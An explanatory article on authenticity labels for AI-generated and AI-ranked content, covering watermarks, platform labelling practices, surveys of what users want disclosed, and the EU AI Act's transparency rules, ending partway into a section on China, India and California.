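# Authenticity labels for AI-generated and AI-ranked content: disclosure scores and what users want to be told

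## What an authenticity label is and what it can disclose

An authenticity label is a notice that a search engine, social network or other platform attaches to an item to say something about where it came from. Most such labels now concern artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a video may have a line under it reading "AI-generated", or a photograph may carry a small "AI info" tag. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), an early policy brief from MIT, described the practice as putting visible warnings on AI-made media. That description is now too narrow because AI also writes answers and selects what people see. The term "AI label" therefore covers any notice that AI generated, altered or selected what the user sees.

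Many people now read AI-written text when they search online. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they do not, and 10% were unsure. The 60% includes anyone who ever reads the summaries, so it does not measure how often people read them. Some of the unsure 10% may have forgotten, and others may have read a summary without noticing that AI wrote it. In an August 2025 survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% of those who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

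### Three disclosures on one search page

The label "AI" can mean different things on a single page of search results. Suppose someone searches for how to treat a jellyfish sting. At the top is a paragraph of advice that the search engine's AI has just written. Below it is a picture of a jellyfish on a beach, which somebody made with an image generator. Then comes an article that a doctor wrote without AI, but that the search engine's machine-learning systems ranked above thousands of others.

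A label beside the picture would mean that an AI system produced it, which stays true wherever the picture appears. But the search engine did not make the picture and may have no information about how it was made. Google partly addresses this by letting people ask Google Search "Is this made with AI?" about an image, according to Search Engine Journal. Google then looks for SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that its own generators and those of several other companies embed. Because the searcher has to ask, this helps only people who already suspect that an image is AI-generated.

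Beside the paragraph of advice, the label would mean that the platform's own AI wrote the answer, which the company knows for certain. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes its summaries as an "AI-generated snapshot" with links and warns that "AI responses may include mistakes". The searcher mostly lacks other information, namely which pages the advice came from and whether the summary reports them correctly. The same situation arises outside search. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms in 2025 and found that ten used generative AI themselves, for example to summarise users' posts and videos. Quora also posts AI-written answers to some of its users' questions.

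The doctor's article differs from the other cases because a label on it would describe its position on the page and nothing in its text. In its guide to its ranking systems, Google identifies several as AI: BERT, neural matching, passage ranking and RankBrain, which relates words to concepts so that a page can appear without containing the exact words of the search. If systems like these help to order the results generally, an "AI-ranked" label would be true of nearly every result, and the searcher would learn nothing from it about any particular one. A reader who sees "AI" next to the doctor's name may well also conclude that AI wrote the article. A useful disclosure about ranking would have to explain why one page came above another, which is much harder than stating whether AI was used. Research on AI labels tends not to address ranking; Gao and colleagues, for example, excluded pages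 about AI in recommendation systems from their data.

Writing and ranking overlap in the summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* explains that the company built its core ranking systems into the summaries so that top web results support their content. A reader told only that AI wrote the advice on jellyfish stings would not know that automated systems also helped choose whose advice to repeat.

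### What "authentic" can mean

People call an item "authentic" in at least four senses: it is human-made; it is unaltered since someone wrote or photographed it; it is truthfully sourced, meaning it comes from the person, place and time it appears to come from; or it is true. Items often have some of these properties but not others, as some invented items from the same search show.

| Item | Human-made | Unaltered | Truthfully sourced | True |
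|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary that gives correct advice and links to its real sources | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article by a named person who recommends urine for the sting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real photograph of a closed beach, ten years old, captioned "this morning" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Holiday snapshot of a jellyfish, with a passer-by removed by AI | Mostly | No | Yes | Depends on what the viewer takes it to show |

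An AI label covers the first two columns at most. Germani and Spitale (2026) oppose such labels for this reason in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They argue that disinformation depends on an intention to deceive, whatever tool is used, since a person can invent a harmful lie unaided and an AI system can produce accurate teaching material. A label about the tool therefore gives readers no information about whether the content is true, though many will take it as a warning. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, makes a related point about political images, which may be staged, taken out of context or misleadingly framed without any use of AI.

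The argument is strong for text and weaker for realistic pictures. A sentence about jellyfish is right or wrong regardless of who typed it. A photograph of a crowded beach persuades because a camera was presumably there, and if none was, the picture is no longer evidence of a crowd. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between people's worry that AI-written text will sound less suspicious than older fake news and their worry that AI-made images will seem to prove events that never happened. Knowing how an image was made therefore helps a viewer judge whether it is true when it purports to record something.

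Even "human-made", the plainest of the four senses, is a matter of degree. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) describes a spectrum that starts with raw material, such as an untouched photograph, and moves through light edits, such as a grammar check or a contrast adjustment. Next comes "ultra-processed" content, where software swaps a face or rewrites whole paragraphs, and last comes material that is synthetic from the start. Germani and Spitale discuss a book that is hard to place on this spectrum. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici published *Hypnocracy* under the invented name Jianwei Xun, and later revealed that he had woven passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own writing. He says nobody can tell who wrote what. The book also lacked truthful sourcing, since its supposed author did not exist, and no AI label would have revealed that. Regulators and platforms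 still have to draw a line on the spectrum, and they draw it in different places.

### Kinds of label

Because "authentic" has several senses, platforms have built labels for different purposes. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which explain how an item was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In one of their experiments, the process label on an image included the words "generated using artificial intelligence", and the harm label included the words "could mislead people".

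A process label belongs on every AI-made item, including harmless ones, so a platform needs to know an item's history to apply it. Harm labels are only for misleading items, which means somebody has to judge what each item claims. A harm label works if people believe and share the item less. A process label may work even if people share the item as much as before, as long as they understand how it was made, and a fall in sharing could be an unwanted side effect. Google's warning that AI responses may include mistakes falls between the two, because it concerns the risk of being misled but appears whether or not the answer is wrong.

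Viewers separate how an item was made from whether it is true less neatly than researchers do. Wittenberg and colleagues found that simply labelling an image as AI-generated made people believe a misleading post less. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. A platform that intends a label only to describe how an item was made should expect some users to treat it as a judgement about whether the item is true.

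Labels also differ in who applies them. A self-declared label relies on the creator's statement, usually a box ticked at upload. A platform-applied label comes from the platform, which reads a mark in the file or runs a detector, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. The creator knows how the content was made but may not want to disclose it, while the platform has less reason to protect the creator's reputation but often has to infer whether AI was used.

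YouTube uses both creator declarations and automated detection. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare photorealistic material that they generated or meaningfully altered with AI. Since May 2026, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the company has also applied a label itself when a creator has declared nothing and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. A creator who disagrees can change the label unless YouTube's own AI tools made the video, the file carries metadata in the C2PA format (an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin), or a manual review led to the label. In effect, YouTube gives a record made at creation more weight than the creator's declaration, and gives its detector's estimate the least.

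A label puts an item in a category, while an authenticity score places it on a scale, with a number or grade meant to show how far people can take it as human-made, genuine or traceable. Scores are appealing because AI involvement comes in degrees, but a single score can have several meanings. A score of 70 out of 100 on the jellyfish picture could mean that a detector is 70% confident a person took it, that 70% of the picture is original, or that 70% of its editing history is on record. A picture could rate high on one of these measures and low on another.

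### From creation to display

Whatever form the notice takes, the information behind it has to pass intact from one party to the next. Sekwenz describes labelling as spreading responsibility among the companies that supply AI systems, the people and organisations that use them, the uploaders, the platforms and finally the audience. The jellyfish picture's history could be lost at any of these handovers.

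A generator may embed a watermark or attach provenance metadata, a record of where the file came from. In *Get helpful context with About this image*, Google promised such a mark in the original file of every image from its own generators, so that people could see context if they found the image elsewhere. Germani and Spitale note that some open-source models include no watermark, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each used schemes the others cannot read, although the spread of SynthID to more companies has begun to ease this problem.

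Germani and Spitale cite attacks that erase up to 99% of a watermark's signal, and forgeries that add one to human work. Honest editing also makes watermarks less reliable. Meta's Stable Signature watermark stays in an image however much an artist paints over it, so the finished work is still identified as AI-generated. SynthID's text watermark becomes much harder to detect once someone rewrites or translates the passage. Because neither watermark weakens in proportion to the human contribution, a platform cannot use a watermark to tell how much AI was involved.

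A platform may learn that content involved AI from the creator's declaration at upload or from a signal it detects. It then applies its own rules about what to show, and these can leave the information where few viewers see it. According to Meta's help page, content with a signal of AI creation gets an "AI info" label on the post itself, but if the signal indicates only modification by AI, viewers have to open a menu to find out. YouTube likewise puts its notice for unrealistic or animated AI content in the expanded description.

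Labels can also be lost when content is shared. Sekwenz reports that the European Commission's guidelines on elections recommend that labelled content keep its label when others share it on the same platform. This does not cover a screenshot posted on another platform. If the jellyfish picture has no label when it reaches a page of search results, a photographer may have taken it, or it may have lost its mark earlier. Meta acknowledges this in a note: "Not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it." But Germani and Spitale warn that once labels are common, people may take unmarked items for real, a tendency known as the implied authenticity effect.

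The other two parts of the search page have much shorter chains. The company that generates the summary also displays it, so no information has to be lost until someone copies the text elsewhere. Ranking leaves no mark in any file. Only the platform knows how it ordered the page, so outsiders depend on what it chooses or is legally required to disclose.

### How platforms came to label AI content

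Platform labels are only a few years old. TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) announced a tool for creators to label their own AI-made videos and a test of automatic labels. In 2024, YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* introduced a similar tool and required creators to use it for realistic altered or synthetic material. Meta began to mark content "Made with AI" in May 2024, but its systems relied on signals that editing software wrote into files after even minor changes, so photographers found the label on their real pictures. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites PetaPixel tests in which one of Photoshop's AI tools triggered the label after an edit to a "tiny speck". Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was wrong less often but told viewers less,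 because it covers content either made or merely edited with AI, as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains. China and the European Union have since introduced legal duties to label. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, called on the company to show details of where media came from at scale and to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

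## What users say they want to be told

Most people tell pollsters they want to know when AI has made what they are looking at. The size of that majority depends on how the question is worded, and some of the organisations asking it have a commercial interest in the answer.

Pew Research Center has the least obvious stake in the results. It takes no positions on policy, its main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, and it recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports its results. Verasight, which sells surveys, paid for the poll in its own *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, and a clear-cut result is good advertising for the company. Meltwater, which sells media monitoring to marketing and public relations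 departments, released its poll jointly with the pollster YouGov. According to the Daily Tribune (2026), a Philippine newspaper, Meltwater's product chief took the findings to mean that brands which are open about AI can build more trust, a conclusion that is useful to Meltwater's customers. *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels* (Lee, 2026) reports a poll of social media users by the Korean research firm Opensurvey.

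| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023 US adults, 9–15 June 2025 | How important it is "for me to be able to tell" whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text | 76% extremely or very, 17% somewhat, 6% not too or not at all |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Whether they are for or against compulsory "clear labels" on content that AI has made or substantially altered | 71% favour (50% strongly), 6% oppose, 23% neutral or unsure |
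| Meltwater and YouGov, from the Daily Tribune | Nearly 10,000 people in seven markets, released April 2026 | Whether creators or platforms should disclose AI-generated content (exact wording not given in the article) | 86% say yes |
| Opensurvey, from Lee | 900 Korean users of YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, released September 2026 | Whether platforms should disclose that AI made content | 85.6% say yes; 54.1% call it "absolutely necessary" |

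These percentages don't show that demand rose from 71% to 86% in a year, because the surveys aren't directly comparable. Verasight let people say they were neutral or unsure, and nearly a quarter did. The populations also differ, because all of Opensurvey's respondents use the platforms in question.

Pew's question differs from the others more than it seems to, because it is about being able to tell AI work from human work and does not mention labels. Search Engine Journal nevertheless headlined its report "Most Americans Want AI Labels" and told readers that 76% want AI content labelled. That reading is understandable, since only 12% of the same respondents were extremely or very confident that they could tell the difference, and 53% were not too confident or not at all confident. People who want to tell the difference and cannot might well welcome a label. They might equally welcome a tool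 that checks a picture on request, training in what to look for, or less AI content altogether, and Pew's 76% is compatible with all of these.

Lee writes that 37.8% of respondents to the Korean poll wanted to know which parts of a post used AI. But Jin (2026), in a Korean report headlined "If it's AI, say it's AI", ties that figure to advertisements and reviews, so the poll offers little evidence about ordinary posts. Jin also reports that a larger share, 54.7%, wanted a clear statement of whether AI was used at all.

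Narrower polls also find support for labels. *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (NL Times, 2026) covers a survey by NVPI, the Dutch entertainment industry's trade body. The survey also found a growing preference for human-made music. NVPI's members include record companies that compete with AI-made songs, so they benefit if the public distrusts those songs.

All these polls are about AI-generated content, so they don't show whether people want to know that AI ranked their search results or chose the next video in their feed.

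### What a majority does not settle

None of the questions in the table mentions a drawback of labelling. Verasight asked about "clear" labels, which few people would oppose. Its respondents did not have to consider the photographers whose real pictures Meta had marked "Made with AI", or a screen with a notice under every second item. A designer would learn more by asking how many wrongly labelled photographs people would accept in exchange for catching most of the AI-generated ones. They might well accept very few, in which case a label applied only when the evidence is strong would suit them better, even if it missed many AI-generated pictures.

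The polls are also a poor guide to how much users care about labels compared with other improvements. People answering a questionnaire about AI are already thinking about AI, and they were not asked to choose between a label and, say, faster removal of scams. The Korean poll does allow one comparison. Among respondents who recalled an annoying advertisement, 13.2% said that it seemed AI-made, while 20.7% complained of exaggeration and 18.7% of repetition.

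Some evidence suggests that labels rank high among the things people want done about AI. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, describes seven events that the British government held as part of a consultation on children's online lives. By Illingworth's account, the most common request from young people there was that companies label AI-generated content. Illingworth is a commentator who thinks the government should have listened, and the young people who attend such events are not a random sample. Still, ranking one demand above others is better evidence of priority than saying in a survey that one favours it. The government did not mention labelling in its response.

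The best available figures on whether people would look at labels come from news. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. The institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, ran the survey with the University of Copenhagen. Although 77% of respondents used news daily, only 19% said they saw AI labels on news every day, and another 9% said weekly. Daily sightings ranged from 6% in the UK to about a third in Japan and Argentina. These low figures must partly reflect how few outlets label anything, but the institute also points out that labels can be hard to spot and that people misremember, so a publisher cannot tell from a low figure whether to add labels or make existing ones bigger.

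Many people do not check sources even when they can. In the same survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links, and 28% said they rarely or never do. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how often people click. A poll in which 86% want disclosure therefore does not show that 86% would read it.

### Beyond yes or no

For *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) held two workshops on the draft European AI Act in December 2023 and January 2024. Sixteen participants moved between flip charts headed who, what, when, where, why and how, and wrote down questions about the clauses that would require disclosure. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, the researchers had 149 questions. They included "What should be disclosed?", "Who cares?" and "Who is going to be responsible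 for the consequences?"

The participants were researchers, designers and engineers, most of them between 25 and 34, so the catalogue records what specialists thought users would need. It is still fairly useful, because several of its questions concern problems that came up later: where on a page to put the notice, how to avoid overwhelming people with information, where people can check a suspicious item, and how free users should be to hide the classification entirely. Later surveys partly answer four of the questions that matter most to a label's content.

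The first thing users want to be told is how much the AI did. Across the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The share rose to 21% if a person had some oversight, 43% if a person did most of the work with some help from AI, and 62% if a journalist worked without AI. Being comfortable with AI's role is not the same as wanting to be told about it, but these people treat "AI helped" and "AI wrote it" as different things. A "made with AI" label covers both, so it doesn't help a reader who is content with one but dislikes the other.

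Comfort also depends on the task. More than half were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar (55%) or translating (53%). Fewer accepted AI-written headlines (41%), articles rewritten for different audiences (30%), realistic images in place of a missing photograph (26%) or an artificial presenter or author (19%). In general, people are more comfortable with AI working on existing material than with AI supplying what they will see or hear.

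Only 33% of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among those who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. The readers who most need reassurance are therefore the least likely to believe the label "reviewed by an editor", so the claim has to be one that somebody can verify.

Pollsters have paid the least attention to who is responsible for mistakes, and the surveys here give no figure for how many people want to know. The workshop participants asked about it, and readers of medical or financial advice probably care too. For AI answers in particular, people also want a way to reach the source. In Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), people who get news from chatbots were relatively more likely than users of search or social media to say they click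 through to verify a story.

That report is the institute's latest annual survey, with 97,520 respondents in 48 markets, and its AI questions this year focused on using chatbots for news. The share of people who do this weekly rose from 7% to 10%, while 20% trust the answers and 37% trust news in general. The share concerned about what is real or fake online rose four points to 62%. This last figure covers false news of every kind, including news written without AI, so it doesn't measure demand for AI labels.

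What people want to know also depends on the type of content. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* uses answers from the same 5,023 adults, who imagined liking something or finding it useful and then learning that AI was involved.

| What AI turned out to have done | Would think less of it, or of the person | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Helped write a political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
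| Written an informative news article | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting | 49% | 48% |
| Made a song | 38% | 58% |

The Meltwater and YouGov poll found the same order, with 53% accepting AI-generated content in entertainment, 47% in advertising and 21% in news. Younger Americans object more to AI-generated art and music. Among those under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% the song, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over. A platform with a young audience should therefore not assume that its users don't mind AI in music and art.

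Pew also asked about AI making decisions, and 57% of respondents said they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if they found out that AI would decide on it. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about AI that selects rather than generates, though a lender's decision affects a person much more than the order of search results does.

### Where readers and writers disagree

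Self-declaration depends on creators agreeing with their audience about what to disclose, and earlier evidence suggested that they may not. In a Trusting News survey of over 6,000 people, 93.8% of news readers hoped that journalists would disclose their use of AI, while several studies have found writers hiding theirs. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites this work and examines which aspects of how a text was written make disclosure seem necessary, and to whom.

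In an August 2025 study, 727 US adults each considered one invented situation in which somebody writes with the help of AI. Some imagined reading the text and others imagined writing it. The situations covered different kinds of text, such as a job application, a tutorial or a piece of fiction. They also varied in whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort the writer made, whether the writer directed the AI according to a definite plan or let it set the direction, and whether the AI's words went into the text more or less unchanged. Each participant then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

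Whether the writer or the AI led the work mattered most to readers. The odds of a reader calling disclosure necessary were about 71% lower when the writer steered the AI than when the writer let the AI lead. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this would turn a group that is 75% in favour of disclosure into one that is about 47% in favour.) The odds were about 2.6 times as high when the writer put the AI's words straight into the text, and roughly half as high when the writer could have done comparable work alone.

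Neither effort nor the purpose of the text made a detectable difference. The result for effort surprised Fang and colleagues, since people often value work by the labour that went into it. Pew did find that people react differently to speeches and songs, but it asked whether people would think less of the item, while Fang and colleagues asked whether the writer needed to mention AI. Someone can think a songwriter ought to mention AI and still enjoy the song just as much. Fang and colleagues also did not test political speeches or news, where Pew found the strongest reactions.

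Writers responded to steering in the opposite way from readers. Those who imagined directing the AI were slightly more likely to call disclosure necessary than those who imagined letting it lead, with odds about 36% higher. The study's statistical evidence is stronger for the difference between readers and writers than for the writers' shift alone.

Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. In the statistical model, this figure describes one particular case, in which the writer let the AI lead, made little effort, could not have done the work alone and used the AI's text only indirectly. If the writer steers the AI instead and nothing else changes, the model's coefficients imply a gap of only about 5%. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in texts where AI took the lead. Readers most want to hear about these texts, so a platform that relies on creators'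 own judgement will tend to lose the most wanted disclosures first.

The reason writers feel this way is less clear. Fang and colleagues suggest that people give themselves too much credit for joint work, or that AI is now so common in writing software that they stop noticing it. Either could explain a general gap, but neither explains well why the gap nearly disappears when writers steer the AI. Perhaps writers find it easier to admit the AI's help when they directed it.

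The participants were only imagining these situations, and people tend to imagine themselves as honest, so the gap between real readers and real writers may be wider. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reports a survey that shows this gap. Half said they would publish such work without disclosing it, despite believing that other people should disclose.

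Fang and colleagues propose that creators describe their use of AI on the four dimensions tested in the experiment, with software drafting the statement from a record of the writing session. This would help with disclosing effort and directness. It is less promising for showing whether a writer could have managed without AI, because readers can't check the answer and writers have a strong incentive to overstate their ability.

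### Information or control

Some people who ask for labels may want to see less AI content. A label doesn't help them much, because they have already looked at the item by the time they read it. Pew's June 2025 survey offers some indirect support for this. It found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. But the question covered all uses of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, so the results don't measure how many people want a switch to turn off AI content in their feed.

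A few platforms have built such switches. In July 2025 the search engine DuckDuckGo added a setting that hides AI-generated images from its image results. It uses hand-compiled blocklists of sites known for these images, and DuckDuckGo warned that it would not catch everything. Pinterest added a setting in October 2025 that shows fewer AI images in categories such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor. In November 2025 TikTok introduced a slider that lets people choose to see more or less AI-generated video.

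These tools suit someone who dislikes AI art and would rather not think about it. They don't help the 58% of Americans who say that discovering AI behind a song would not change their view of it, or someone who needs to see a properly labelled fake video of a politician because everyone else is talking about it. Some people need information about content and others need control over what they see, and often the same person needs each at different times.

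To give users control over AI-generated pictures, a platform also has to know which pictures are AI-generated, and mistakes in hiding pictures are harder to notice than wrong labels. A photographer who sees "AI info" on a real picture can complain, but if a filter drops the picture from someone's search results, neither the photographer nor the searcher is likely to find out. A blocklist makes this worse in one respect, because blocking a site that hosts mostly AI images may also hide some human work. Without labels on the remaining content, a TikTok user who moves the slider has little way of knowing whether it did anything.

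### What users require of a label

The following requirements have unequal support, and the weaker ones are marked as such.

1. People can tell whether AI made an item, or changed it in a way that matters, without having to spot the signs themselves. Pew's results support this directly.
2. The notice distinguishes help from authorship and names the part or task that AI handled.
3. For writing at least, readers learn whether a person or the AI led the work. Creators are least inclined to volunteer this when the answer is the AI.
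4. Readers learn whether a person checked the result, in a form that somebody can verify, and who answers for errors. The evidence on responsibility is thin.
5. The notice is most prominent where AI would change people's opinion most, as in politics and news, with allowance for younger audiences who also mind about art and music.
6. People notice it in normal use. No amount of stated support for labels can establish this.
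7. The label is right often enough to rely on, and people know what its absence means. No poll here measured how many errors users would tolerate, but a label that is often wrong cannot help anyone to tell the difference.
8. People who want less AI content can act on the information, and a creator whose work a filter hides by mistake can find out and object. The second half is a matter of fairness to creators more than a demand that users have made.

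## Deciding what has to be disclosed

A workable disclosure rule settles which media it covers, how much AI involvement triggers a label, whether the item must also look real or be likely to deceive, and who or what is exempt. It helps to take these questions in order, because an item excluded at one step doesn't have to be checked at the next. If a law leaves out text, for example, an AI-written product review needs no label, however misleading it is.

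### Three possible rules

A rule that all AI use must be disclosed is the easiest to state. Creators don't have to judge whether an edit was important, so they have less room to excuse themselves from disclosing it. This is an advantage because readers and writers in Fang and colleagues' experiment disagreed most about texts where AI had taken the lead. If everyone complied, people would also know that AI played no part in an unlabelled item.

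But the label, like a watermark, would not show how much AI contributed. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes this point about the watermark that the AI company Anthropic adds to text from its Claude models. A student who hands in an unedited AI essay and a scientist who has a chatbot correct her English would get the same label. The University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* distinguishes provenance (whether AI was involved) from authorship.

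A narrower rule labels only items that people could take for records of real things. A fake photograph of a flood would need a label because it gives people false evidence, but a drawing of a dragon would not. Labeling fewer items makes each label more likely to be noticed. But the rule doesn't help people who dislike AI content for reasons other than deception, such as those who told Pew they would think less of a painting if AI made it. It also requires predicting what viewers will believe, which is harder than recording which software the creator used.

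The remaining option is to label only substantial AI contributions. This comes closest to the distinction that the Reuters Institute's respondents drew between AI help and AI authorship. It also means that a photographer who removes a speck of dust doesn't have to label the picture. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one digit in a photographed contract alters almost none of the picture but can reverse what it proves. Rule-makers therefore tend to define "substantial" by whether the meaning changed, which again requires them to judge what viewers will understand.

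A regulator can combine these rules by requiring hidden marks, which software can read, on nearly everything and visible labels on much less. The European Union has done roughly this.

### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the Commission's interpretation of it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an older law on online platforms, adds another provision.

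| Provision | Who it addresses | Content | What it asks for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers, meaning those who supply generative AI systems | Images, audio, video and text | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), on deepfakes | Deployers, meaning those who use AI professionally | Realistic images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic | A disclosure people can see or hear | Lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
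| AI Act, Article 50(4), on text | Deployers | Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | A disclosure readers can see | No duty after human review, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms and search engines | Realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video, whatever the tool | Prominent markings, as one way to reduce risk | Listed as an option, not a direct duty |

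The AI Act duties also have exceptions for law enforcement. A company that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output under Article 50(2). The guidelines limit this transition period to marking and detection, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also excludes deepfake labels, so a business that published an unlabelled deepfake in September could not rely on it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page of questions and answers, is worded as if the extra time also covered visible labels under Article 50(4). Deepfakes made before 2 August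 need no label, but a public-interest text that AI wrote in July needs one if its publisher released it in August without human review.

Whether disclosure is required often depends on what counts as standard editing. The European Commission counts spelling correction, noise reduction, minor colour adjustment and red-eye removal as standard editing, and also exempts AI translation. It does not exempt AI summaries, rewriting that changes a text's style and meaning, or removing a person from a photograph when this changes what the picture conveys. Adding human work to an item does not exempt it. Article 50(2) does not cover systems that only rank or recommend existing items, but other rules do.

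The exemption for personal use leaves a larger gap. Article 50(4) does not bind people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, and the Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. The company behind the AI tool must still mark the file, but a personal user who posts it need not disclose that it was made with AI. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, point out that this could exempt a large share of social media users.

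The AI Act doesn't require platforms to step in, either. A platform that merely hosts other people's content is not a deployer, so the Commission can only encourage it to preserve marks and labels. Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings as one possible measure. Platforms may choose others, although the Commission's election guidelines recommend labelling. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA provision also covers convincing fakes made by hand in Photoshop.

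### When something is a deepfake

The European Commission divides the AI Act's one-sentence definition of a deepfake into four criteria, and an item must meet all of them to count as one.

1. *Resemblance.* The item is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. *Existing.* The subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed.
3. *Persons, objects, places, entities or events.* "Entities" here means animals and other living things.
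4. *False appearance.* The item would falsely appear to a person to be authentic (really what it purports to be) or truthful (factually correct).

The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to cover a photorealistic image of an invented woman, because such a woman could exist. This reading stops people from avoiding the label by inventing a witness instead of impersonating one, and it suits the law's purpose of reducing deception. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. As Rijsbosch and colleagues note, legal scholars had disagreed over whether the definition covers more than identifiable people and events, and a court could still prefer the stricter reading.

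Whether content has a false appearance depends on the setting and the audience. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count. Neither does a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, provided the advertisement doesn't mislead buyers about the car. An AI image that makes a product look better than it is can count. The creator's intentions don't matter, but the creator must consider everyone the item can be expected to reach, including children and people with little experience of AI. On a public feed, somebody will probably believe almost any realistic picture, so the test is easy to meet. Even so, trained annotators do not always agree on which posts qualify.

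### Why the Code of Practice dropped two categories

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in June 2026, which companies can sign to show that they comply with Article 50(2) and (4). Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the first draft would have made deployers sort their content into two categories. According to the law firm Ashurst, "fully AI-generated" content was content that AI produced without any authentic human-authored input (for example, a picture made from a prompt), and "AI-assisted" content combined human and AI involvement.

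The drafters removed the split in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) presents the change as part of a simpler, more flexible code. The introduction to the Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the drafters made elements going beyond the AI Act voluntary and left the scope of key definitions to the Commission's guidelines. Both documents give reasons for the revision as a whole, but neither gives a specific reason for removing the split.

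*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, from the sceptical newsletter aicentral, suggests that the drafters tried and failed to define what counts as AI-generated. It compares a photographer who uses AI to remove a power line from a picture with a propagandist who uses it to generate a fake picture of a politician. Both have used generative AI, but a good definition would have to distinguish between them.

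The legal explanation seems stronger. Article 50(4) imposes the same duty whether AI generated a deepfake or manipulated it, so compulsory sorting would have added an obligation that is not in the Act. The categories would also have worked badly. "AI-assisted" would have covered both an article with one AI-written paragraph and one with a single human-written paragraph. It would also have covered a real photograph with a swapped face, which may deceive people more than an image that AI made from scratch.

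The deletion still leaves readers without information they want about whether AI helped or did the work. The second draft encouraged an optional second layer to restore some of this information. People could open it to see what AI had changed.

### China, India and California

China comes closest to labelling everything. Gao and colleagues describe its measures as requiring labels on AI-generated content in any medium, including text, that people distribute publicly online. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, dates the measures to 1 September 2025 and says they require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The measures also require platforms to state how sure they are that an item is AI-generated.

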